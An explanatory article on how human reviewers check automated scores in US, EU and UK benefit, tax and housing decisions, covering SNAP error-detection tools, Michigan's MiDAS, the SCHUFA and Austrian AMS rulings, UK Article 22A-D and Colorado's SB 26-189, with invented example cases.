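# Meaningful human review of automated benefit and housing decisions

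## Where scores and reviewers enter benefit and housing decisions

Public agencies and landlords use software to help decide who receives a benefit, whom to investigate, which homeless person gets the next vacant home and who may sign a lease. The software's output, here called an "automated score", may be a number, category, flag or recommendation, and may come from fixed rules or from a model trained on past cases. Many laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require a person to check such scores, or let the affected person (the applicant, claimant or tenant) ask for a check. The reviewer is the person who does the checking, and their task is to prevent a mistaken score from leading to an adverse decision (a refusal, cut, suspension, debt, eviction or worse terms) or to undo that decision afterwards.

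### Four uses of scores

The simplest use is applying eligibility rules. A benefit program sets limits on income, household size, age or disability, and software compares them with what the applicant has entered. Michigan uses a system named Bridges for SNAP (food assistance), Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities) and other benefits. The consulting firm Deloitte has operated the state's Medicaid eligibility system since 2006, under contracts worth roughly $768 million. According to KFF Health News' *I just wanted to give up* (2026), the system wrongly placed people with disabilities in more limited coverage or refused them altogether. One of them was Marie Noon, a 48-year-old with a rare inflammatory arthritis, whose application Michigan turned down after she lost her private insurance. The attorney who helped her overturn the refusal attributed it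 to an IT error. Deloitte says it found no anomalies that cause routine denials, and the state says it knows of no widespread problem. Because this kind of software applies fixed rules, a mistake in the coded rules will recur in every case with the same features, but a reviewer who opens a single file may see only one odd refusal.

A city with 40 vacant supported homes and 900 homeless applicants has to rank the applicants. Many American communities have done this with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that converts a homeless person's answers into points. A higher score is taken to mean greater need and gives the applicant a stronger claim on the most intensive housing help. Because the score relies on applicants' own answers, someone who plays down an illness to a stranger will look less needy than she is.

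Private landlords mostly buy their scores from tenant-screening companies. The company gathers an applicant's credit history and eviction court records, often with criminal records as well, and sends the landlord a report, a score or both. SafeRent Solutions, a US company, has sold landlords such a score. The underlying records usually stay with the screening company, or with the courts and credit bureaus that supplied them, so the landlord may decide without ever seeing them.

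Agencies also use scores to flag cases for possible fraud or error, and this is where American states are now spending money.

### The tools that states are buying for SNAP

SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food. The federal government used to pay the full cost of these benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or higher will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of that cost. The national error rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent.

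Rebecca Plevin's *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help* (Proof News) reported on what states were buying in response. Marketplace quoted her on the risks of automating safety-net programs. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, in Newsweek, repeated her findings and the figures above.

Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with rule-based indicators to look for inconsistencies before the state approves a case. A department spokesperson told Michigan Advance that the case reader uses Google's Vertex AI platform and that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision (*Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that the tool had done 17,500 reviews in three months.

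Blake attributes $150,000 in potential payment errors to all 17,500 reviews, or about $9 a case, but Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) attributes the same amount to about 1,500 case reads, or $100 a case. Both describe only potential errors, and Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly. The ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group, has filed a public records request about the tool.

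Nevada has spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that gives the state's benefit determinations a monthly risk score, so staff can start with the cases where an error is most likely and the most money is at stake. SAS (2026) announced that caseworkers had used the first two months of results to identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments. This figure comes from the vendor and leaves out underpayments. Nevada also says that the system has led to no wrongful denials or delays, but the reliability of that claim depends on how well the state checked the cases it refused. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000, and Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine-learning technology despite questions from seven Democratic members of Congress.

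Most payment errors are not fraud. The payment error rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments. Kelly Cantrelle, a deputy administrator at Nevada's benefits agency, told The Nevada Independent that the most common causes are unverified housing costs, income that changes between renewals and clerical mistakes by caseworkers. Knezek conflated error and fraud when he spoke to the Michigan senators. He described the tool first as a way to target the cases most likely to contain a payment error, and then as a way to target those "most likely for fraud."

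Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) points out that states currently pay no penalty for wrongly refusing or ending an eligible household's benefits. The rate counts a mistaken reduction in a family's benefit as an underpayment, but it leaves out wrongful refusals. Pressure to lower the rate therefore gives reviewers an incentive to settle doubtful flags by refusing benefits, though nothing published so far shows that workers in these states do so.

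### False positives, false negatives and thresholds

Most risk scores fall along a range, so someone has to choose a threshold for flagging cases. Suppose an agency has 10,000 SNAP cases, 500 of which contain a payment mistake, and software scores each case from 1 to 100. The agency sets the threshold at 80, and the software flags 600 cases. Workers review them and find a mistake in 300. The other 300 are false positives, meaning flagged cases with nothing wrong in them. Nobody reviews the 200 cases with mistakes that scored below 80, which are called false negatives.

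Now the agency lowers the threshold to 60. The software flags 1,800 cases, 450 of them correctly, and misses only 50 mistakes. But it also flags 1,350 households with correct files, and at ten minutes a case, the reviewers' work grows from 100 hours to 300. A better model would reduce both kinds of error. With the same model, changing the threshold reduces one kind only by increasing the other, and the two kinds harm different people. A missed overpayment loses public money, while a false flag that no reviewer catches can leave a household unable to buy groceries.

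When fraud is rare, a larger share of flags are false. If 50 of those 10,000 households were committing fraud, and the software caught all of them but wrongly flagged 2 percent of the others, it would produce 50 correct flags and 199 false ones, so about four in five flagged households would be innocent. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told Michigan Advance that actual fraud rates are low, which leaves developers little data to train on and leads to many false flags and many missed cases.

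In an extreme case, Michigan automated the review of its unemployment cases in 2013 with a system named MiDAS. Within two years more than 40,000 people faced charges of misrepresentation, and the agency demanded roughly five times what it had paid them. The state's Auditor General later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93 percent involved no fraud. According to the Benefits Technology Advocacy Hub, the system averaged a claimant's whole income instead of looking at individual paychecks, and it treated any discrepancy, however minor, as fraud. The averaging itself created discrepancies that the system then treated as fraud.

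In housing, cutoff scores can depend on capacity. A landlord may choose a minimum score because it keeps the number of applicants manageable. When a city ranks people for supported homes, the number of vacancies sets the cutoff. If there are 40 homes, the person ranked 41st waits, even if she is only one point behind the 40th because of a misheard answer.

### Three points at which a person may review

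A human reviewer can examine a case before the decision takes effect, when the affected person asks for it to be reconsidered, or on appeal. The cases of two invented people illustrate how useful each review is.

Joan Pruitt is a home-care aide with one child. Her employer pays her $820 every two weeks, or about $1,780 a month on average. She renews her SNAP benefits in a month with three paydays and uploads all three pay stubs. The software adds them up to $2,460, which is over the limit for her household (say $2,300), and flags the case. Gary Tolliver drives a delivery van and has applied for a one-bedroom apartment. A screening company has attached to his file an eviction case against another man of the same name. His score is 540, and the landlord's minimum is 600.

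Before the decision takes effect, Joan's file goes to an eligibility worker. If the worker opens the pay stubs, which are the primary evidence, the dates will show within a minute that she can override the flag and approve the renewal. If the worker has only a line on a screen that reads "income over limit," and forty more to clear before lunch, Joan gets a refusal letter. Gary's application reaches a leasing agent, who sees a score of 540 and a recommendation to decline, but no court record. Three other applicants scored above 600.

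A reconsideration is a second look, on request, by the body that made the decision. Joan phones the office. A second worker who re-enters Joan's three pay stubs will get $2,460 again unless they also ask how often her employer pays her. Gary asks the landlord to reconsider, and the landlord refers him to the screening company. The company takes three weeks to remove the other man's case, and somebody else has moved in by then.

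**On appeal**, an official who had no part in the original decision hears the case. Joan can ask for a hearing, where the official examines the stubs and can order the state to pay what it withheld. By then she has gone two months without help. Gary has no real equivalent, because tribunals do not ordinarily review a private landlord's refusal. He would need a legal claim, perhaps against the screening company over the false record, and winning it would probably get him money but not an apartment.

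An agency can pay a benefit late, but a landlord can't offer an applicant an apartment that has already been rented to someone else. For someone like Gary, the outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the first screening, which he doesn't know is happening.

The later two points also reach only people who come forward. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people falsely accused by MiDAS, told Michigan Advance that some people on benefits have no computer or cannot meet the tight deadlines for a challenge. Gilman explained that an appeal before an administrative law judge was the only way to have a person look at a case in that system. She said even this review meant little because the system's determinations could not be explained to the judge.

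### Nominal and substantive review

The two eligibility workers who might handle Joan's case have the same job title and use the same button. Joan gets substantive review from the one who reads the dates, who examines the case, can change the outcome, and does so when it is wrong. The other gives her nominal review, which is recorded but doesn't change outcomes. In both cases, an agency could truthfully report that a person had approved the decision.

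Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, has a name for the second situation, "quasi-automation," in which a person merely rubber-stamps what is otherwise a fully automated decision. He was worried about a gap in the law. Special rules, such as those in European data protection law, apply to a solely automated decision, one taken without meaningful human involvement, and an organization might escape them by seating somebody in front of the screen. To tell the sham from the real thing he proposes seven criteria:

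- how much time the person has for the task
- how well qualified she is to do it
- how much legal liability falls on her if it goes wrong
- what support she receives
- whether she must adapt to the system or the system was designed to serve her
- whether she has all the relevant information
- whether she has the authority to change the decision and regularly does so

The more liability a reviewer carries, the more Wagner suspects that her employer keeps her there to take the blame. His cases come from self-driving cars, border searches and the moderation of Facebook posts, where time limits are very short (he cites an average of 12 seconds for an EU border guard to assess a traveler). A benefits worker may have longer, but the criteria don't depend on the setting, and an outsider could check most of them from staffing records and case logs.

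In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) identify four conditions that a reviewer must meet to reduce the risk of harm, each necessary and together sufficient. She must have causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the outcome, and epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation and her options. She also needs self-control, so that she can stay attentive and carry out her decisions, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to fulfil the purpose of her role.

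A reviewer can meet some of the conditions and not others, so checking each one helps explain why a review failed. The judge in a MiDAS appeal had the power to overturn a fraud finding but, if Gilman is right, lacked the knowledge to assess it. Gary's leasing agent may be free to accept him, but she doesn't have the court record, and her aim is to fill the apartment with as little trouble as possible. Sterz and colleagues also warn of role conflict, which arises when someone uses a system to do her job and is also supposed to guard against its faults. A SNAP worker whose office is trying to get under 6 percent is in roughly that position.

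Neither account is a test that an agency could apply as it stands. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because different settings demand different amounts of power and knowledge. Intentions are also hard to audit. Sterz and colleagues derived their conditions from conceptual argument and a reading of earlier research, not from an experiment on reviewers.

Wagner also takes it as a bad sign if the person only very rarely disagrees with the machine. The problem with this criterion is that a reviewer might rarely disagree because the machine is rarely wrong, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the example with the threshold at 80, half of the flags were false, so a reviewer who overrode 5 percent of all flags would miss at least 90 percent of the false ones. If only 2 percent of the flags were false, a reviewer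 who overrode 5 percent would be overriding some correct ones. An agency can learn very little from the override rate until it knows, from some other source, how many of the scores were wrong.

The two accounts differ somewhat on accountability. Wagner treats heavy liability as a symptom of sham review, while Sterz and colleagues think that having to explain herself can make a reviewer more careful. They add that this duty can backfire, because a reviewer who must file a report after each override may let the system's output stand if she doubts she could justify changing it. In Joan's office, a worker who read the pay stubs and approved the renewal would have to fill in a form that a worker who clicked "refuse" would avoid.

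## When the law treats a decision as made by a person

In the European Union, the legal rules that apply to Joan Pruitt could depend on which of the two eligibility workers handles her case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. It doesn't cover a decision by the worker who reads the pay stubs, but it may cover a refusal by the worker who sees "income over limit" and clicks. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part.

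### The ban in Article 22

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In the leading judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found three conditions in the article. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effect must be legal or similarly significant. The processing may include profiling, which is the use of a computer to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, finances or reliability. A benefit refusal has a legal effect because it changes the person's legal position. Refusing a lease usually has no legal effect, since the applicant had no right to the apartment, but losing a home over a score could well count as similarly significant.

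The article is worded as a right but works as a ban, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An organization may take a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the affected person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if she explicitly consents. The decision must come with safeguards, including a way for her to get a person to intervene. She can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The organization may use sensitive data, such as health records, in these decisions only in narrower circumstances.

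These extra rules don't apply once a person has played a real part in the decision. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so the organization needs a lawful basis and accurate data, and it must be able to prove that it complied. But the affected person can lose the right to learn the logic behind a score. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has held that this GDPR right exists only where there is an Article 22 decision, and it rejected the argument that a possible effect on the person is enough. The ruling strengthens the incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer, which Wagner worried about.

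The EU's data protection regulators anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, human oversight must be meaningful, not just a "token gesture." The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Wagner's longer list covers the same requirements. By the regulators' standard, the worker who refused Joan's renewal without opening the pay stubs made only a token gesture of oversight. The guidelines don't bind courts, though, and they set no minimum for how closely a reviewer must look.

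### When the score is itself the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a private German company that predicts whether people will pay their debts and sells the predictions to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to act against the company, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

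The CJEU held that a credit score itself counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision," and the court read the word broadly enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. The calculation was plainly automated profiling. As for the effect on OQ, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

The CJEU had a practical reason for reading "decision" this way. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. By treating the score as a decision, the CJEU placed the duty on the company that has the information. It also made such scoring unlawful unless an exception applies. It left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law provides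 a valid exception, which that court seriously doubted.

Gary Tolliver's rental application involves the same three parties. If he were renting in Germany and his landlord rejected nearly everyone who scored under 600, the screening company could not defend itself by saying that the leasing agent made the decision. But if the landlord regularly accepted people with lower scores after reading their references, the score would be one input among several, and Article 22 probably wouldn't apply to the company.

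The CJEU didn't say how much reliance is too much. It found "almost all cases" sufficient but gave no percentage. The English translation adds to the uncertainty because it uses "strongly" for the German *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively." The German text is the authentic one because a German court referred the case.

A court deciding whether people or software made the decisions has to find out what the loan officers read and whether they were free to disagree. Refusal rates, like override rates, aren't enough to establish this, because an officer who reads every file may turn down nearly as many low-scoring applicants as one who reads none.

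### Selecting tax returns and benefit claims

A benefits agency often both calculates a score and acts on it, so the gap between SCHUFA and the bank doesn't arise in the same form. A more common problem for agencies is a score that only selects cases for checking. In April 2024 the Dutch state secretary for tax asked the national data protection authority whether the automated tools that select tax returns and applications for income-related allowances needed new legislation.

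The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens replied in October with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), a 20-page legal analysis. The authority did no fact-finding of its own, so the advice explains what the law requires but does not show whether Dutch agencies were complying.

The authority reads "profiling" broadly. An agency is profiling if it selects returns above a certain amount because people above that amount tend to make mistakes, but not if it selects them because a different statutory rate applies. In the second case, it is applying a rule to a known fact and predicting nothing. An agency that marks 1 percent of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99 percent as low-risk.

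The authority reads "decision" just as broadly, to cover any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. Selecting someone for a manual check is a decision in this sense, so most disputes about selection will be about whether it significantly affects the person.

According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an ordinary, foreseeable check is not normally significant. Neither is the time and effort of answering questions, or a higher chance that the agency will discover a mistake in the applicant's favor. Anyone who applies for public money can expect some checking. But selection can be significant if it raises the chance of serious consequences, or if its effects last, repeat or extend to other dealings with the state. The authority drew partly on two 2023 rulings of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal about Ola and Uber drivers, in which automated decisions had affected drivers'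 work and income. In its reading, the court considered what a type of decision could do to people, not only what happened to one driver.

The advice also requires the reviewer to review a selection before it has consequences. To judge whether the selection rule picked this person correctly, she needs to know how the rule works and how it shapes the final decision. For example, if the computer in effect decides which claimants receive a home visit, and the official doesn't know how the selection rule works, the authority would treat the visit as the result of a solely automated decision. The visit would be unlawful unless a specific law authorized it.

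In the absence of such a law, the authority says an agency may use automated risk selection only on five conditions:

- it has investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it
- it checks periodically whether discrimination is occurring anyway
- the affected person feels no consequences until a person has meaningfully intervened
- the selection has no other significant effects automatically, such as storage or sharing of the flag for other uses
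- the affected person can find out enough about the selection

The conditions exclude some technology. The authority thinks an agency can't use a selection rule whose criteria nobody can properly test, because a person who suspected discrimination might have no effective way to prove it in court. The authority's example is the weights in a neural network.

The authority distinguished three situations for the Dutch tax returns. Software accepts most unselected returns and issues the assessment with no human involvement. This assessment has legal effect, but Dutch law permits it because it rests on the figures in the return and not on a prediction about the taxpayer. An official examines each selected return and must at least check whether the assumption behind the selection holds for this taxpayer. For example, if first-time homeowners often make mistakes, she has to check whether this one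 did. The resulting assessment falls outside Article 22 unless she doesn't know how the selection rule works.

In the remaining situation, the burden comes from being selected for checks. A single full check of a return, or even a single inspection of a self-employed person's books, isn't significant. Selection may become significant if being selected one year leads to selection in later years, or if a rule gives some group a substantially higher chance of investigation year after year. An agency that looks at each check separately would miss this, so it would have to follow the same people over several years.

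The authority also objected to how Dutch law authorizes automated decisions. The statute exempts public bodies from the ban when no profiling is involved, but leaves each body to devise its own safeguards. The authority considers this provision invalid because the law itself must impose the safeguards. The general law on administrative procedure can often fill the gap, provided that agencies also follow it in automated cases. For instance, software must flag payment demands that are unexpected or large for the person's means, so that she can give her view before she has to do something irreversible to pay. It should also detect mistakes that cost the citizen money, not only those that cost the state.

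In 2025 the authority examined the tax administration's actual practice. It found that the administration did not always have meaningful human review after selection, or could not show that it had. Being unable to show review is legally close to not having it, because the GDPR makes the organization responsible for demonstrating that it complies, as the CJEU noted in SCHUFA. An office where officials examine every selected return carefully but record only the result may therefore have trouble defending its decisions.

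The authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. It isn't legislation and creates no duties beyond those in the GDPR, but it sets out how the regulator expects organizations to arrange human intervention. It has four parts, on people, technology and design, process, and governance. The 2024 advice focused on what an official must know about the selection rule. The 2025 guidance also covers the system she uses and the organization she works in, where a well-informed official can still fail because she lacks time or a usable screen.

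### The Austrian jobseeker score

Austria's courts have considered how much a reviewer's formal authority counts. In 2016, the public employment service, AMS, began developing a scoring model named AMAS. It estimated how likely a jobseeker was to work a certain number of days within a set period, using factors such as age, sex, education, health, care duties and previous career. It then placed the jobseeker in a group with high, medium or low prospects. The model left out motivation, debt, addiction and housing. Advisers were to use it for every jobseeker from January 2021.

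A person's group affected what help they could get. The largest share of support was to go to people with medium prospects. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could use 90 to 95 percent of the support measures but not the expensive specialized training courses.

The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before the national launch. It accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the last word, but considered those guidelines too weak a guarantee. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It reasoned that advisers had to discuss the score with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide for themselves, and that AMS had trained them not to accept the score without question.

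Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the higher court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned the lower court's judgment (*Ro 2021/04/0010-11*, 2023). It pointed out that the bank had made the final decision in SCHUFA too, so a purely formal separation between the score and the final decision could not settle the matter. Training might show that advisers didn't rely *exclusively* on AMAS, the court wrote, but the score could still be *decisive* for the group in which a jobseeker was placed. The lower court had made no findings about what else the advisers considered or how much weight they gave it, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back. If the score proved decisive, AMS would need a law authorizing it, and the court saw no suitable provision in the statute governing the service.

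This seriously weakened the claim that a person always decides, because an agency could give its staff full authority to disagree, train them to use that authority, and still be running a solely automated system.

On September 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again, this time after examining how advisers were supposed to use the score. PPC Land lists the features that persuaded the court. Advisers interviewed each jobseeker before assessing her prospects. They could see a detailed explanation of the score and ask a designated colleague to check whether the score was plausible. They could change the score, and the software could not overwrite their correction. Offices tracked the changes so managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the model's result. The court concluded that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" when their own assessment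 differed.

These features meet much of what the EU regulators and the Dutch authority ask for, and some of them, like the protection against overwriting, are easy for another agency to copy. They are weaker evidence of substantive review, because they show what advisers could do and what AMS told them to do, and none of them measures how often advisers changed a wrong score. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court answered that nothing indicated the advisers would do so here. But AMS had run the system only as a pilot, so the court could not examine what happens after several years of compulsory use with a full caseload.

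The ruling allowed no ordinary appeal, but the authority could still bring an extraordinary one, as Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) explains. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, also describes the decision as supporting continued use of AMAS. But Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, said in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that the 2020 ban had forced the service to delete everything connected with the system, which had cost about €2.5 million, and that it would not revive it.

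### The UK's new articles

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on February 5, 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Parliament did not define "meaningful", although Colorado has a statutory definition of meaningful review. It required only that anyone deciding whether human involvement was meaningful consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

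The larger change is to the rules that apply once a decision counts as solely automated. The EU bans such decisions, with exceptions. The UK now generally allows them if the organization has a lawful basis and provides the safeguards in Article 22C, which include human intervention on request. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on significant decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. These require either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. Many benefit claims involve illness or disability, so the stricter rules will often affect welfare agencies even though they no longer apply to most businesses.

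Under the UK rules, an organization therefore has less to gain from adding a token human reviewer, because it can automate openly and offer review afterwards. But the safeguards still depend on how the agency classifies its decisions. If it wrongly treats them as human, the affected person doesn't get the rights in Article 22C and may have no way of knowing she was entitled to them.

Article 22D lets the government make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. A minister could require real scrutiny in a type of benefit case, or declare that a lighter procedure is enough. In the second case, the legal classification would no longer depend on what reviewers in that program did.

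The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a revised draft of its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on March 31, 2026. The draft describes a solely automated decision as one where "there is no meaningful human involvement in the decision." Under the draft, an organization must also apply a separate test of whether the decision is significant. The draft was still out for consultation in June 2026, and the ICO planned to keep the older version available until it had finished. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. An agency that designs its review around the draft risks the ICO changing the text.

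UK courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after Brexit, but they may take it into account. So it remains open whether a UK court would treat a score as a decision in its own right or would look only at the official who acted on it.

### "A person always decides": Universal Credit

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people with low incomes. The model helps choose which claims go to Targeted Case Review, a program that checks whether existing payments are correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported the trial in 2026.

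The department says that the model does not decide whether someone should receive benefits, and does not change or close claims. A spokesperson promised that a member of staff would "always" make the decisions on selected cases. The spokesperson also said that Targeted Case Reviews had already saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. Dame Sarah Healey, the department's permanent secretary, described the model as a way to help officials prioritize. She said that existing safeguards and equality standards would apply, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly.

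The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, replied that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. A model that learns from past cases could repeat the pattern. The Lab also objects to the burden of the reviews because, according to its research, only 21 percent find a payment error. Campaigners want claimants to know why the department picked them, but the DWP says it must keep some criteria confidential to protect the benefit system.

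If the 21 percent figure is right, the department finds no payment error for 79 of every 100 claimants it reviews. The figure describes the reviews but doesn't measure the new model. It could even support the trial. At a rate of 21 percent, the department has to review 10,000 claims to find 2,100 errors, and the other 7,900 claims are correct. A model that raised the rate to 40 percent would find the same number of errors in 5,250 reviews, and would review only 3,150 people whose payments were right. The critics' objection would then be about who those 3,150 people are. If most were disabled, the model would have improved the overall rate while directing most of the unnecessary reviews at one group.

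The department's promise applies after a claim is selected for review, when an official decides whether to change the payment. If she examines the claimant's evidence and is free to find nothing wrong, this decision isn't solely automated, even though software chose the file. But the promise doesn't specify who decides that a claimant must undergo a review. Healey's description suggests that officials have some part in this. IBTimes UK doesn't report what they see, or whether they can decline to review a claim the model has selected.

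Whether this gap has legal consequences depends on whether selection counts as a significant effect. The Dutch advice doesn't apply in the UK, but by its reasoning a single review in which the claimant sends in bank statements and answers questions would probably not qualify, however unpleasant she finds it. A claimant who lives on the benefit has more at stake than most taxpayers, though, and the answer would change if selection alone could stop her payments while she looked for documents. It could also change if the model kept selecting the same people, or if the department kept a flag on their records after a review had cleared them.

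For most claimants, the department is probably right that selection alone isn't a significant decision. The Lab's complaint about older tools is strongest where they repeatedly select the same groups, because repetition could make the effect of an ordinary check significant. Testing this would require the department to publish how often the model selects the same claimants again, broken down by age, disability and nationality.

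Keeping the criteria confidential from claimants may be defensible, since people who know what triggers a review can avoid it, but keeping them from reviewers would be harder to justify. The Dutch authority expects an official to know how the rule works so that she can check whether its assumption fits the case. A reviewer who has time to go through the whole claim from the primary evidence arguably doesn't need to know why the model selected it, and might judge it more fairly without knowing. But a reviewer who has ten minutes will look for whatever she thinks the model found, and without the criteria she has to guess what that was.

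## Laws that require a human reviewer

Whether Article 22 and its British replacements apply depends on how much a person took part in a decision. Other laws are written for decisions that people and software make together, and they require the organization to provide a reviewer who has certain knowledge and powers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is a detailed example. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. It replaced a broader 2024 AI law that Colorado never put into practice, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* (2026).

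The law lists both housing and public benefits among its subjects, but the state's Department of Law interprets it as excluding government agencies. Under that reading, it would help someone like Joan Pruitt much less than its text suggests.

### When a score triggers the law

The law covers software that uses personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output for a decision about someone. The output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning that it is more than a *de minimis* (trivial) factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking the person or narrowing the choices. The law doesn't cover clerical uses.

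If Gary Tolliver were renting in Colorado, the state's law would almost certainly cover the decision to refuse him, because the leasing agent saw his score of 540 and chose among applicants by score. The law applies even when a person makes the decision, as long as the score affected it. Article 22 might not apply, because the agent took part in the decision.

The law's reach is less clear when the agent also reads the applicant's references and pay stubs. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible standards in August for the public to choose between. Under the first, a score is *de minimis* only if its effect is trifling, regardless of whether other factors mattered more. Under the second, it can be *de minimis* if other, independent information played a significantly larger role. If an agent relied mainly on references and a little on the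 score, the law would cover the decision under the first standard but might not under the second.

Under both versions, the Department will presume that a score materially influenced a decision if the score concerns the individual, the decision-maker sees it and the outcome agrees with it. The company can rebut this with evidence, such as a record showing that the agent reached her own judgment before she saw the score. The Department kept the presumption in the interim draft it issued on October 6. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the draft also made it relevant whether internal materials direct staff to treat the score as authoritative, and whether the software uses data that the decision-maker couldn't reasonably check herself. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an employment example in which the presumption applies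 to a tool that scores candidates for promotion, even if the manager interviews all of them and reads their files.

Business groups wanted the law to apply in fewer cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Colorado ADMT Comments* that the law should not apply where a person reviews a score and exercises independent judgment, even if she often agrees with it. In its view, the test should be whether she has the practical ability and authority to override the score. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a person keeps full authority over the decision.

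The Chamber is right that agreement alone proves little. But in the jobseeker case, Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof found that the score could be decisive even though advisers had the authority to disagree with it, and the Chamber's test would bring back that weakness. The presumption leaves the company to produce the evidence, which it is in the best position to do. Writing down her view before opening the score would take an agent a minute or two.

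### Agencies and fraud tools outside the law

The law lists "essential government services and public benefits" among its subjects, including decisions about eligibility and renewal. But its duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado" who uses the software. According to Mondaq, the Department stated in its cover letter to the October draft that the law does not apply to state and local governments, but encouraged them to comply voluntarily. On this reading, a state office that cut off Joan's SNAP would owe her nothing under this law. The letter doesn't bind a court, but only the Attorney General enforces the law, so his department's reading will largely settle the matter in practice.

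The law would still cover private organizations that give out aid. One example in the August proposal is an organization that gives lower-income home buyers grants toward closing costs and rejects an applicant whose income the software puts above the limit.

The law also exempts "technologies used for fraud prevention," including identity verification. If the law applied to benefits agencies, this exemption would exclude many of the most harmful flags from review. It could already matter in housing, where a landlord may use one product to score applicants and another to detect forged pay stubs. If the second product wrongly marks Gary's real pay stub as a fake, the landlord can argue that the exemption covers the flag, so Gary has no right to a review of it. But the exemption ends with "controls required under state or federal law," and a court would have to decide whether those words limit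 the whole exemption or only the last few items. If they limit all of it, Gary would have a stronger claim to a review, because no law generally requires a landlord to run forgery-detection software.

Other exemptions cover most health providers and insurers, low-stakes or routine decisions, and tools that only summarize or organize information for a person to read. A tool that summarizes Gary's file would be exempt, but one that ends its summary with "high risk" would probably not be, because that label is a classification.

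### From refusal to review

A company must give notice before it uses an automated score, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the score's role in it. It must also explain her rights and tell her how to find out which product and what kinds of data it used.

She can then ask for her data and have factual errors corrected, but this right doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. Gary could have the other man's eviction case removed, but he couldn't demand that the 540 be corrected. He would need the landlord to run the score again. He could ask for this under the August proposal, since the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) define reconsideration as repeating the decision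 process with the correct data.

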